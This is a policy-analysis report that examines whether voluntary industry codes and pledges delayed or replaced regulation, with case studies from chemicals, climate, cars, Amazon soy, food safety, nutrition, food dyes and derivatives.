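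Responsible Care did not prevent government regulation for long. Vidovic and colleagues report that government rules covered 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. In 1990, a year after the programme began, Congress added section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act, which led to compulsory accident planning at chemical plants. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, discuss this section alongside Responsible Care, which required managers to assess the risk of accidents and write emergency plans. The code may have made such a law easier to accept by showing that companies could comply. But Bhopal gave both the industry and Congress a reason to act, so the law might have passed just as soon without the code.

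The code may have done more to hold back a law on plant security. After the September 2001 attacks, Senator Jon Corzine proposed a bill to make chemical plants assess their vulnerability and consider safer chemicals and processes. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The association opposed the bill, pointing to the security rules it had just added to Responsible Care. The full Senate never voted on it. Congress passed a security law in 2006 that did not require plants to consider safer chemicals.

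That looks like four years of delay followed by a weaker law, but the industry also lobbied hard and might have gotten the same result without a code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Michael Givel, who read confidential documents from the association and concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The documents are good evidence of what the association wanted, but not of how much the code helped it succeed.

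### The 33/50 programme

Responsible Care was the industry's own code, but the 33/50 programme came from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1991 the agency invited companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined. They chose their own targets, and the EPA imposed no penalty on those that missed them. Releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

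It is doubtful how much of these reductions the programme caused. The EPA measured progress from 1988, so it counted three years of reductions made before the first invitations, as well as reductions by companies that never joined. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies were already phasing them out because of an international treaty.

Economists disagree about how much the programme itself reduced releases. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found that participation reduced chemical companies' releases from 1991 to 1993, and Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam also found a reduction. Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found no reduction in several industries. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna concluded that most of the fall followed a trend that had begun before the programme. The programme therefore cannot be credited with the full 50% fall, but it may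 have had a modest effect in some industries.

Congress passed the main law on these chemicals a few months before the 33/50 programme began, so the programme could hardly have prevented it. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act listed all 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants and told the EPA to set strict standards for the factories that emitted them. Some participants were probably just making cuts that the law would soon require anyway.

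Such a programme can still weaken enforcement of existing laws. Innes and Sam found that the EPA inspected participants less often. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note that companies certified under Mexico's Clean Industry Program can in effect delay inspections and possible fines. The break-even calculation omits this effect because it covers only laws that have not yet passed.

### Germany's climate pledge

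In March 1995, shortly before the first United Nations climate conference met in Berlin, German industry associations promised to cut their energy use or carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions per unit of output by "up to" 20% by 2005, compared with 1987. After criticism, they dropped the words "up to" in 1996 and changed the starting year to 1990. Critics cited by Börkey and Lévêque said the pledge required slower progress than industry had made before. The new starting year made the target even easier to meet, because the figures now included inefficient East German factories that were about to close or modernise. By 2000, industry was close enough to the target to agree on a stricter one of 28%. The earlier trend suggests this was because the first target was easy, not because companies had tried unusually hard.

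Besides shelving its rules on waste heat, Helmut Kohl's government gave voluntary action priority over an energy tax. It might not have introduced the tax even without the pledge, because it wanted one for the whole European Union (EU) and other member states were blocking that. The Social Democrats and Greens won the 1998 election and introduced a German energy tax in April 1999, while the pledge was still in force. The pledge therefore delayed the tax by four years at most.

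The pledge may have done more to weaken the tax. Manufacturers at first paid only 20% of the new standard rates on electricity and heating fuel. The pledge gave them an argument for special treatment, but so did foreign competition. Sweden also gave its manufacturers a large discount on its carbon tax, without a comparable pledge.

The waste-heat rules never came back. Two parties had campaigned for an energy tax and could revive it when they won power, but few voters had heard of the waste-heat rules. This fits Maxwell and colleagues' model, in which a code is most likely to prevent a law when campaigning for the law is hard.

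### The European carmakers' agreement

Carmakers made a similar bargain with the European Commission. In 1996, when new cars emitted an average of about 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre, EU governments set a goal of 120 grams by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised to reach 140 grams by 2008, and the Commission said it would propose a law if the industry failed. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same promise for 2009.

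New cars emitted an average of about 172 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2000 and 154 in 2008. Carmakers needed to cut 4 grams a year to meet the target, and they managed 2.3. The association had made the promise for the whole industry and published no targets for individual companies, so no single carmaker was clearly to blame. Some of the progress would have happened without the agreement, because more drivers were already choosing diesel cars, which emit less CO2 per kilometre.

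The Commission announced in February 2007 that it would propose a law, and the EU adopted one in April 2009. The regulation set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and a target of 95 grams for 2020. Every manufacturer received its own target, based on the weight of its cars, and faced fines of up to €95 per car for each gram above it. Average emissions fell by more than 5 grams a year from 2008, to about 127 grams by 2013.

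This comparison makes the law look better than it was. High fuel prices and new car taxes in several countries also pushed buyers towards smaller cars. The official figures came from laboratory tests, which carmakers became better at exploiting. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that real emissions were 9% above the official figures in 2001 and 42% above them in 2015. On those estimates, official emissions fell by 30% over the period, but emissions on the road fell by only about 8%.

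The decade between the carmakers' promise and the law was partly preparation and partly delay. To monitor the agreement, the EU required governments from 2000 to collect data on the emissions of new cars, and legislators later used such data to design the regulation. The agreement's failure also made it hard for carmakers to argue that they needed no law. But the EU could have collected enough data in two or three years. The Commission waited much longer because it had agreed to judge the industry by a target for 2008, and it did not act until the industry was clearly going to miss that target.

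Even so, a law proposed in 1998 would not necessarily have been a good one. Germany, which has Europe's largest car industry, helped to weaken the regulation in 2008, after the voluntary approach had failed, and it would have had a stronger case for doing so ten years earlier. The agreement probably delayed binding rules by several years rather than the full decade, and earlier rules would likely have been modest. The law that passed was weaker than the original goal. New cars did not reach an official average of 120 grams until 2015, five years after the latest date governments had set in 1996.

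### The Amazon soy moratorium

Brazil's soy moratorium was a voluntary code stricter than the law, and the law helped to destroy it. Under pressure from environmental groups and foreign buyers, the main soy traders agreed in 2006 to stop buying soy grown on newly deforested land in the Amazon. The government later endorsed the moratorium. The traders eventually set the cut-off date at July 2008, to match Brazil's forest law. That law allows landowners in the Amazon to clear 20% of their land, whereas the moratorium excluded soy from any land cleared after the cut-off.

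The Amazon soy moratorium seems to have worked. A study published in *Science* in July 2026 found that it reduced deforestation in areas at risk by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium*). Deforestation in the monitored municipalities fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022, while the area planted with soy in the Amazon grew by 344% (Gonçalves, 2026, *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode acelerar desmatamento na Amazônia*). The moratorium did not cause all of this fall, because the federal government also policed illegal clearing more strictly for part of that time. Researchers from WWF Brasil and Greenpeace took part in the *Science* study (Cardoso, 2026, *Fim da Moratória da Soja pode ampliar destruição da Amazônia*). Greenpeace had campaigned for the moratorium, so its researchers had an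 interest in a favourable result.

Farmers objected that the traders were punishing them for clearing land legally. The main soy-growing states passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part in the pact. *Sustainable soy* (Chandrasekhar, 2026) describes how the traders also faced an investigation under anti-cartel law. Similar legal threats have troubled climate alliances of banks. In January 2026 major traders withdrew from the pact.

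On August 12, 2026, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium had been lawful but also upheld the state laws. Companies may make such agreements, but states may deny tax benefits to those that do (Macia, *STF valida moratória da soja*, 2026). The court also ended the antitrust cases (Folhapress, *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça*, 2026). That removed one threat to the pact, but companies that took part could still lose tax benefits. The traders' association welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense, and Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight any attempt to recreate it.

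The *Science* study estimates that the end of the moratorium could lead to as much as 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over ten years. There is little sign that the moratorium forestalled a stronger law, since the legislatures of the soy states were pushing in the opposite direction. For almost 20 years, the moratorium probably protected forest that the law would have let farmers clear. But Brazil never made its terms compulsory, so most of that protection depended on the traders' willingness to stay in it.

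### How typical are these cases?

Well-known codes may be unusually good or bad, but *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015) covers many more schemes. For this report, the RSPB, a British bird conservation charity, searched the web for published assessments and found enough information to score 161 schemes. Just over half were in the EU, and not all were environmental.

The reviewers gave each scheme a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to three criteria, which were how ambitious its targets were, whether it met them and how many companies took part. They calculated the average and the product of these scores. The product is much harsher. A scheme that meets ambitious targets but attracts few companies scores 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.67 and a product of zero. The product makes sense as a measure of impact, because a scheme that almost no companies join will change little however good its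 rules are.

| What the RSPB assessed | Share of assessed schemes that performed poorly |
|---|---|
| Ambition of targets | 78% |
| Achievement of targets | 64% |
| Participation | 57% |
| At least one of these | 82% |

Fewer than a fifth of the schemes had enough information for the reviewers to score them on all three points, so the 82% is probably too low by the reviewers' own criteria. Among schemes that operated alongside other policies or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% scored at least 0.5 on every point assessed, compared with 8% of the rest. That agrees with Segerson and Miceli's model, in which a stronger threat leads to a better agreement. However, "the rest" included schemes for which the reviewers had no information about threats or other policies, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between well-documented schemes and obscure ones.

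The RSPB campaigns for environmental regulation, and its review criticises the British government's policy of regulating only as a last resort. Its views could have influenced the scores, especially for ambition, because scoring ambition means judging how much a scheme should have attempted. However, the reviewers published every scheme's score, and three academics commented on a draft. The review also reports results that complicate the case against voluntary action, such as large improvements by some individual companies.

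A more serious limitation is that the reviewers could rarely tell what would have happened without a scheme. Without knowing that, they could not judge a code's effect from whether it met its targets. They also did not score any laws on the same scale. Laws can have unambitious targets and poor compliance too, so the review cannot show how often a law would have done better.

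## What did voluntary food codes achieve?

Food policy allows closer comparisons between codes and laws. Britain set voluntary targets for sugar in biscuits during the same years that it taxed sugar in soft drinks. In the United States, government inspectors check whether some food producers comply with a code, while other producers hire their own inspectors. The evidence is better on nutrition than on food safety, because governments can regularly measure how much salt and sugar people consume, while outbreaks of food poisoning are rare.

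### California's leafy greens agreement

Trade associations published voluntary safety guidelines for growers in 1998. In September 2006, Californian spinach contaminated with a dangerous strain of E. coli made 204 people ill in 26 US states and Canada. Of these, 104 went to hospital and three died, according to *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. Kohnke (2007), in *E. Coli in California's Leafy Green Produce*, links 22 outbreaks to the state's leafy greens.

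Dean Florez, a state senator, introduced three bills in February 2007. They would have sent state inspectors onto farms, made growers follow set practices and keep detailed records, and created a system for tracing contaminated greens to their source. Violators would have faced fines of $10,000 to $25,000. Western Growers, a trade association whose members handled 90% of California's fresh fruit and vegetables, preferred a voluntary scheme, the California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement.

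Only handlers, the companies that pack, ship or process the crop, can sign the agreement. According to California's Department of Food and Agriculture (CDFA), those who sign may accept produce only from growers who follow the agreement's safety practices. Joining is voluntary, but members must accept audits by state inspectors, some of them unannounced, under USDA oversight. By 2009 the agreement covered more than 110 companies and 99% of the market, as Food Safety News reported in *LGMA Policing 99 Percent of Market* (2009). Because the industry wrote the rules and the state audits compliance, this is a case of co-regulation.

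The agreement helped to defeat Florez's bills. The state Senate passed them, but in June 2007 the lower house's agriculture committee rejected the tracing bill by 5 votes to 2 and never voted on the others, according to The Produce News' *California leafy greens bills die in legislature*. The committee's chair, Nicole Parra, said it had blocked the bills because it supported the agreement instead, according to *California lawmakers shelve E coli bills* by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Legislators rarely say that a code prevented a law. Still, a committee sympathetic to farmers might have found another reason to reject the bills.

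California probably lost less than this suggests. Kohnke writes that the farm practices in the bills were close to the industry's own, and the agreement soon covered nearly the whole crop. The state mainly gave up extra testing for bacteria, stricter record-keeping, the tracing system, the fines and the power to recall or destroy contaminated produce. The code probably delivered a large share of the law's yearly benefit, so by the break-even calculation it could make up for a fairly long delay.

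In the second half of 2007, inspectors carried out 368 audits of 184 checks each and found that members complied more than 99% of the time (Produce Processing's *California marketing board releases first audit*). This could mean that growers had changed a lot or that the rules required little. Their costs suggest that they had changed, since growers surveyed in 2008 and 2009 reported that their seasonal spending on food safety had more than doubled (Oregon State University's *New Report From California Assesses Cost of Leafy Greens Food Safety Program*).

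It is much harder to say whether fewer people fell ill. Outbreaks vary widely from year to year, and laboratories have become better at detecting them, so simply comparing the number of outbreaks before and after 2007 would be misleading. Outbreaks continued after the agreement, including one in late 2019 in which romaine lettuce from California's Salinas Valley made 167 people ill.

The agreement did not prevent federal regulation for long. In 2009 the industry proposed a national version, and USDA was still considering it when Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act, which required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set binding standards for farms. The resulting Produce Safety Rule of 2015 addresses many of the same hazards, such as dirty water, manure, animals and poor worker hygiene, but it covers many more crops and applies nationwide. Because California's growers had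 worked under similar requirements for years, economists at the USDA Economic Research Service interviewed seven leafy greens companies there to learn what the rule might mean for other farms. The agreement therefore gave officials useful evidence about costs. It is less clear that the agreement sped up the law, since Congress was also responding to outbreaks in other foods.

### Audits that suppliers paid for

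One of those outbreaks came from the Peanut Corporation of America. In 2008 and 2009, salmonella in its products killed at least nine people and made nearly 700 ill, according to Supermarket News. A private auditor, AIB International, had rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in 2007 and 2008. Kellogg, which bought ingredients from the plant, required the audits, but the Peanut Corporation paid for them (Quality Assurance Magazine's *Kellogg Scrutinizes Food Suppliers Due to Peanut Recall*). AIB gave the plant 910 points out of 1,000 in March 2008, and a second auditing firm gave it 91 out of 100 a month later, Food Engineering reports.

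FDA inspectors later found that a laboratory had detected salmonella in the company's products 12 times. Each time, the company had the products retested and shipped them after a negative result (Marler, *Preview of FDA Form 483 Inspectional Observations of Peanut Corporation of America*). Audits were supposed to include a review of test results, but Kellogg could not say whether AIB had seen them. Private auditors rarely tested the food themselves. Many companies chose the cheapest audits, which cost as little as $1,000, while an FDA plant inspection cost $8,000 (Marler Clark, *Food safety problems slip past private inspectors*). The customer and the supplier decided what an audit covered, how long it could last and whether the plant got advance notice.

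*Why would anyone brag about AIB*, a post on the food safety blog barfblog, recounts that Nestlé sent its own inspectors to Peanut Corporation plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from the company. Nestlé had a reason to look for problems because contaminated ingredients would have hurt it, whereas a supplier that pays for an audit mainly wants to pass it. Payment only partly explains why the contamination went unnoticed, since Georgia's state inspectors also visited the Blakely plant without uncovering it. Any inspector who relies on a company's records can miss fraud, and Peanut Corporation's chief executive later went to prison for knowingly selling contaminated food.

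Listeria on cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, made 146 people ill in 2011, and 30 of them died. That July, just before the outbreak, an auditor had scored the farm's packing facility 96 out of 100, again a "superior" rating (Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*). Fraud was not the problem in this case. Jensen Farms paid for the audit, and the auditing company, Primus Labs, subcontracted the work.

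Congressional investigators found that the auditor had checked Jensen Farms only against basic industry standards, not the FDA's safety guidance. The farm had bought used equipment partly on the auditor's advice, and the FDA later named it as a probable factor in the outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). The auditor noticed some questionable methods but deducted no points for them (Quality Assurance Magazine's *Jensen Farms Scored High on Private Audit Just Prior to Outbreak*). Retailers often treated such audits as proof that food was safe. But Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012) reports that a representative of an auditing company told the investigators that audits were not intended to help clients improve their standards.

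These audits may have been worse than none for buyers who would otherwise have checked their suppliers, as Nestlé did. Many smaller buyers could not have afforded their own checks and would probably have bought the same peanuts and melons without any audit. A high score was poor evidence of safety for both groups. California's leafy greens growers scored even higher than the Peanut Corporation or Jensen Farms, but they could not choose their inspectors, limit what the inspectors checked or insist on advance notice.

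### England's Responsibility Deal

Too much salt raises blood pressure, and most of the salt in the British diet comes from processed food. In 2006 the Food Standards Agency, a public body independent of ministers, published targets for the salt in 85 categories of food. Companies had no legal duty to meet them, but the agency monitored progress, and ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate. Average salt intake fell by 15%, from 9.5 grams a day in 2003 to 8.1 in 2011, according to *Food and the responsibility deal* (MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues, 2015). All three belonged to or worked for Consensus Action on Salt and Health, a campaign group that had helped design the programme.

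Andrew Lansley became health secretary in 2010 and moved nutrition policy from the agency to his own department. In 2011 he launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies chose which pledges to sign and reported on their own progress. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes his promise of "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". MacGregor and colleagues write that he refused to set new salt targets for 2014 and that many companies stopped or slowed their planned reductions.

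In 2019, Anthony Laverty and colleagues estimated the effect using national surveys that measured salt in urine collected over 24 hours, which is more accurate than asking people what they eat.

| | Yearly fall in salt intake, 2003–2010 | Yearly fall in salt intake, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 grams a day | 0.11 grams a day |
| Women | 0.12 grams a day | 0.07 grams a day |

Laverty and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if salt intake had kept falling at the earlier rate. They estimated that the slowdown caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. If the Deal's approach continued, they expected another 26,000 cases of cardiovascular disease and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025.

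The slowdown is fairly well established, but its cause is not. The study had no comparison group, and its main analysis used only two surveys from after the change, in 2011 and 2014. Companies may also have made the easiest cuts first, in which case progress would have slowed under any policy. When Laverty and colleagues assumed a gradually slowing decline, their estimate of extra cardiovascular cases up to 2018 fell from 9,900 to 6,100. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes said it was plausible, but impossible to verify, that the earlier trend would have continued. Tom Sanders suggested that progress had stalled partly because many people dislike unsalted food. He also doubted the link between salt and stomach cancer.

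MacGregor and colleagues had estimated that four lost years of salt reduction led to about 6,000 deaths. But they assumed that salt intake had stopped falling, and later data suggest that it kept falling at a little over half the earlier rate. Using a simulation, Laverty and colleagues estimated about 710 extra deaths from cardiovascular disease by 2018, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

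All of these estimates compare the Deal with the programme it replaced, which was also voluntary, so they do not show that the Deal was worse than no code. But it may not have been much better than none, because an independent evaluation concluded that companies would have made their salt reductions without it. The old programme had no more legal force, but an outside body set its targets and measured the results, and companies had reason to fear a law if they missed the targets.

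### Sugar targets and the soft drinks levy

In 2016 the British government asked the food industry to cut the sugar in biscuits, cereals, chocolate and other foods by 20% by 2020. It also announced a levy on soft drinks, to begin in April 2018. The rate would be 18 pence a litre for drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24 pence for those with at least 8 grams. Milk drinks and pure juice were exempt, but later received voluntary targets. The UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022) gives the results.

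| Products | Policy | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|
| Food sold in shops | Voluntary target of 20% | Down 3.5% (2015–2020) |
| Food from restaurants, cafés and takeaways | Voluntary target of 20% | Down 0.2% (2017–2020) |
| Packaged milk drinks | Voluntary target of 20% | Down 29.7% (2017–2020) |
| Packaged yogurt drinks | Voluntary target of 20% | Down 7.1% (2017–2020) |
| Packaged blended juices | Voluntary target of 5% | Down 2.8% (2017–2020) |
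| Soft drinks subject to the levy | Tax | Down 46% (2015–2020) |

Companies began changing their recipes as soon as the government announced the levy. By 2019, about 65% of the soft drinks that had been above the 5-gram threshold were below it. The levy raised £240 million in its first year, less than half of what the government had forecast, because so few drinks were still subject to it, according to the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025). Researchers at the Institute for Fiscal Studies attribute nearly 80% of the resulting fall in sugar intake to new recipes. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy*, a study of one supermarket's products, compared eligible drinks with exempt ones. It found that the share of eligible drinks below the threshold jumped by 8 percentage points when the levy took effect, on top of the changes companies had already made.

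The gap between 46% and 3.5% exaggerates the advantage of a tax. Drinks companies can replace sugar with sweeteners fairly easily, but sugar gives chocolate and biscuits much of their bulk and texture, so a similar tax on those foods would probably have achieved less. *Outcomes of sugar reduction policies* (Hashem, Burt and colleagues, 2024) also contrasts a 34.3% fall under the levy with the same 3.5%, but the first figure is for total sugar sold and the second is for the sugar content of food. Total sugar sold in the foods with voluntary targets rose by 7.1%, partly because people ate more at home during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

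Milk drinks are a better comparison, because their recipes are easier to change than those of chocolate or biscuits. Their sugar content fell by almost 30% in three years without a tax, well beyond the target. But their makers still faced the threat of one, because the levy already applied to competing drinks and the Treasury had said it would review the milk exemption in 2020. The case therefore supports voluntary targets backed by a credible threat. Chocolate makers faced no such threat and cut sugar by only 0.9%, although their recipes were also harder to change.

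The government did not introduce a tax on sugary food after the industry missed the food targets. In 2025 it cited practical difficulties with such a tax and chose to continue with "voluntary and regulatory measures", including a plan to make large food businesses report how healthy their sales are. It did tighten the levy. From January 2028 the threshold will fall to 4.5 grams, and the levy will cover sweetened milk drinks. Ministers had proposed 4 grams but compromised after the industry objected, and they promised no further changes before the next election. IFS researchers warn that companies may now change their recipes slightly to avoid the levy, which could cut sugar by less than if they left the recipes alone and customers switched to other drinks.

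### American pledges on food dyes

In April 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked food companies to stop using petroleum-based dyes by the end of 2026. He relied on what he called an understanding with the industry and set no penalty for missing the date. Much of the threat of regulation came from the states. California had already passed a law banning six common dyes in public school food, starting at the end of 2027. In March 2025 West Virginia passed a law banning seven dyes in all food sold in the state, starting in 2028.

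Large companies including Kraft Heinz, General Mills and Nestlé soon made pledges. By June 2026 Nestlé had removed artificial colours from all its US food and drinks, according to *Nestlé USA removes artificial colors in all US food and beverages* (Doering, 2026). The FDA is tracking the industry's progress, and WK Kellogg and some supermarket brands are also changing their recipes, according to *FDA tracks progress as brands ditch artificial colors* (Inklebarger, 2026). But several companies gave themselves until the end of 2027, a year later than Kennedy had asked, so it is too early to tell whether they will keep their pledges.

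Food companies may struggle to find enough natural colouring, as demand for it could rise by as much as 500% (Hyslop, 2026, *Big Food's colour promises are colliding with supply chain reality*). Companies have also gone back on earlier promises. In 2016 Mars promised to remove artificial colours from all its food within five years, then abandoned the plan for its American sweets. General Mills took them out of Trix, a children's cereal, but brought them back in 2017 after customers complained. This time companies have more commercial reason to persist. Sales of naturally coloured products have grown faster than sales of those with synthetic dyes, according to a report by the confectionery industry's trade association and a research institute (cited in Zimmerman, 2026, *How the shift away from artificial dyes is impacting food sales*).

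The pledges did not stop states from legislating. In June 2025, after the first companies had made pledges, Texas passed a law requiring warning labels on food with any of 44 additives, including several dyes, and Louisiana passed its own restrictions. State laws can be fragile too. In December 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of West Virginia's statewide ban.

Federal action has been narrower. The FDA moved in 2026 to revoke its approval of Citrus Red No. 2, but this will have almost no effect because the industry stopped using the dye several years ago (Beach, 2026, *Deadline looms for comments on regulation regarding food dye*). In November the agency banned three solvents used in making dyes, but consumer groups complained that technicalities could still let carcinogens into food (Zimmerman, 2026, *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*).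 Kennedy's decision to seek pledges first may have delayed a broader federal ban, but there is little evidence that the FDA would otherwise have imposed one by now. The agency did not ban Red No. 3 from food until January 2025, more than 30 years after it banned the dye from cosmetics because it caused cancer in rats.

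## What did self-regulation in finance achieve?

Researchers can tell within a few years whether a food code is working, because too much salt or sugar does steady harm, but a gap in financial regulation may do no visible harm for a decade and then help to cause a crisis. American derivatives trading had such a gap, which government auditors asked Congress to close in 1994. Congress did not do so until 2010, and in the meantime Wall Street's largest dealers joined two voluntary schemes that only partly filled it.

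### The derivatives dealers' framework

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share index or the price of oil. Some derivatives trade on regulated exchanges, while others are "over-the-counter", meaning the two parties negotiate them privately. In May 1994 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 15 dealers dominated the American market. According to The Independent, GAO warned that if one of them suddenly failed, the trouble could spread to others and the government would probably have to step in. Seven of the dealers were banks, which already had federal supervisors. The other eight belonged to securities firms and insurers, and GAO asked Congress to bring them under federal regulation because no federal agency regulated them.

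A group of firms from the Securities Industry Association had already proposed a system of voluntary oversight in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dated April 7, 1994 (SIA member firms, 1994). At a hearing the next month, SEC chairman Arthur Levitt said he would ask for a law only if his talks with the dealers failed. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan saw no use for a law, according to American Banker's *Looks like Congress won't go gunning for derivatives this summer*.

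John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible for securities firms, also wanted to give voluntary standards a chance. Another committee was about to vote on a bill when the Treasury asked it to "indefinitely postpone" the vote, citing progress by companies and regulators (American Banker's *House banking panel shelves derivatives bill at urging of Treasury, committee members*). Members of Congress introduced six derivatives bills that year, but none passed.

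The dealers published their framework in March 1995, soon after derivatives losses destroyed Barings, a British bank. The six firms were CS First Boston, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers. They were "clearly hoping to forestall action in Congress", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995). They agreed to follow common internal controls, explain risks better to less expert customers, and send quarterly reports to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. Each report would list a firm's 20 largest exposures to other parties, without naming those parties, and estimate the firm's possible losses using its own computer models.

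The firms kept these promises. In GAO's follow-up review, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), officials confirmed receiving every report due by August 1996 from the five firms that had agreed to send them. (CS First Boston's derivatives affiliate reported to the Bank of England instead.) But the firms had not promised much. The framework left out the three insurers and set no minimum level of capital and no penalty for leaving. Outside auditors reviewed the computer models but gave no opinion on them, because there were no accepted criteria for judging them. A CFTC official doubted that a list of unnamed trading partners would help in a crisis. Neither agency could routinely inspect the affiliates or order them to change anything. GAO called the framework a positive step but said that it did not close the gap.

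### How much of the delay did the framework cause?

By mid-1996 members of Congress had introduced four more bills, all of which had stalled in committee. The next serious attempt came in May 1998, when Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, asked for public comments on whether her agency should regulate over-the-counter derivatives more closely. Levitt, Greenspan and Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin opposed her, as POGO's *How Clinton team thwarted effort to regulate derivatives* recounts. Banks lobbied too. Lawrence Summers, then Rubin's deputy, reportedly phoned Born to say 13 bankers in his office were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead (Public Citizen's *Unregulated derivatives trading*). Even Jim Leach, a Republican who had co-sponsored the 1994 bill that the Treasury stopped, now pressed Born to promise not to impose new rules (American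 Banker's *Washington People*).

In 1999 the President's Working Group, a committee of the main financial regulators, recommended leaving most of the market alone. Congress largely followed its advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, calls the act the most significant change to futures law in 25 years.

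American International Group (AIG), an insurer, nearly collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis, largely because an affiliate had sold credit default swaps without enough money to honour them. These swaps are derivatives that pay out if a borrower defaults. The government committed as much as $182 billion to rescue AIG. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required derivatives dealers to register and to report every swap. It also required many swaps to go through clearinghouses, which collect money from both sides to cover losses (Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives*).

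In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Gensler (2010) said that derivatives "played a central role" in the crisis. Born (2013), who sat on that commission, blames decades of deregulation and failure to regulate new markets. Both had reasons to favour this explanation, since Gensler was seeking new powers for the CFTC and Born had lost the argument in 1998. Four of the commission's ten members dissented from its report. A law passed in 1994 might not have saved AIG, because credit default swaps barely existed then, but it could have given a regulator the power to examine affiliates like AIG's as the market changed.

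Congress passed the law 16 years after GAO asked for it, and the framework probably caused only a small part of that delay. The framework mattered most in 1994, before it existed, when Levitt and Dingell both said they would wait to see what the dealers did, much as the government does in Egorov and Harstad's model. But the bill that the Treasury stopped covered banks, not the six dealers, and industry officials doubted that it had enough votes. Republicans then won control of Congress in November 1994, and Dingell and other Democrats lost their chairmanships. After that, a strict law was unlikely for several years, even without a framework.

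By 1998 regulators' beliefs were a bigger obstacle to a law than the framework was. The Working Group argued that legal uncertainty could discourage innovation and drive business abroad. It also thought that sophisticated traders needed less protection than ordinary investors, according to American Banker's *Capital briefs regulators would leave OTC derivatives alone*. None of these arguments depended on the framework, and Greenspan had opposed a law before the framework was published.

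Those beliefs are harder to separate from lobbying, because officials and dealers largely agreed and people sometimes moved between the two groups. Gerald Corrigan had warned about derivatives as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then moved to Goldman Sachs and chaired the group that wrote the framework. The industry also had a growing business to protect. The CFTC reported that the face value of outstanding swaps and related contracts rose by 154% between the end of 1994 and the middle of 1997.

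Even a small effect in 1994 could have done significant harm, because the next good opportunity took so long to arrive. Suppose Congress had a one-in-ten chance of passing a law that year and the framework eliminated that chance. The expected loss would have been 1.6 years of regulation. The framework did give regulators some useful information, but the firms could have supplied the same reports under a law.

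### The SEC's programme for investment banks

In 2004 the SEC made another voluntary arrangement with Wall Street. Investment banks ran much of their riskiest business through affiliates, while the SEC regulated only their brokerage arms. The European Union had recently required foreign financial groups to show that a regulator supervised the whole group, or face restrictions on their European business. No American agency had the legal power to supervise the largest investment banks in this way. The SEC therefore offered to let a bank use its own mathematical models to calculate how much capital its brokerage arm needed if the bank accepted supervision of its whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined.

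The banks had to maintain a system for controlling risk across the group and let SEC staff inspect their books. They had to report their capital under the international Basel standard and warn the SEC if it was likely to fall below 10% of their risk-adjusted assets. They also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive for a year without unsecured loans. The SEC did not limit their leverage, the amount a bank owns for each dollar of its own capital.

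Bear Stearns met the capital and liquidity requirements but still collapsed in March 2008. Its lenders lost confidence and refused to lend even against safe collateral. Its pool of liquid assets fell from $12 billion to $2 billion in two days, and JPMorgan Chase bought the bank with help from the Federal Reserve.

That September, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) concluded that the programme had failed in its mission. SEC staff knew that Bear's mortgage holdings exceeded the bank's own limits, that its leverage was high and that its risk managers sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities, but they did not make Bear reduce these risks. The SEC also admitted four of the five banks to the programme before it finished inspecting them, and its staff let the banks' internal auditors do work that the rules assigned to outside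 auditors. The inspector general did not claim that any of these failings caused Bear's collapse. SEC staff called the audit "fundamentally flawed" and complained that the inspector general's team had not interviewed the division's senior managers.

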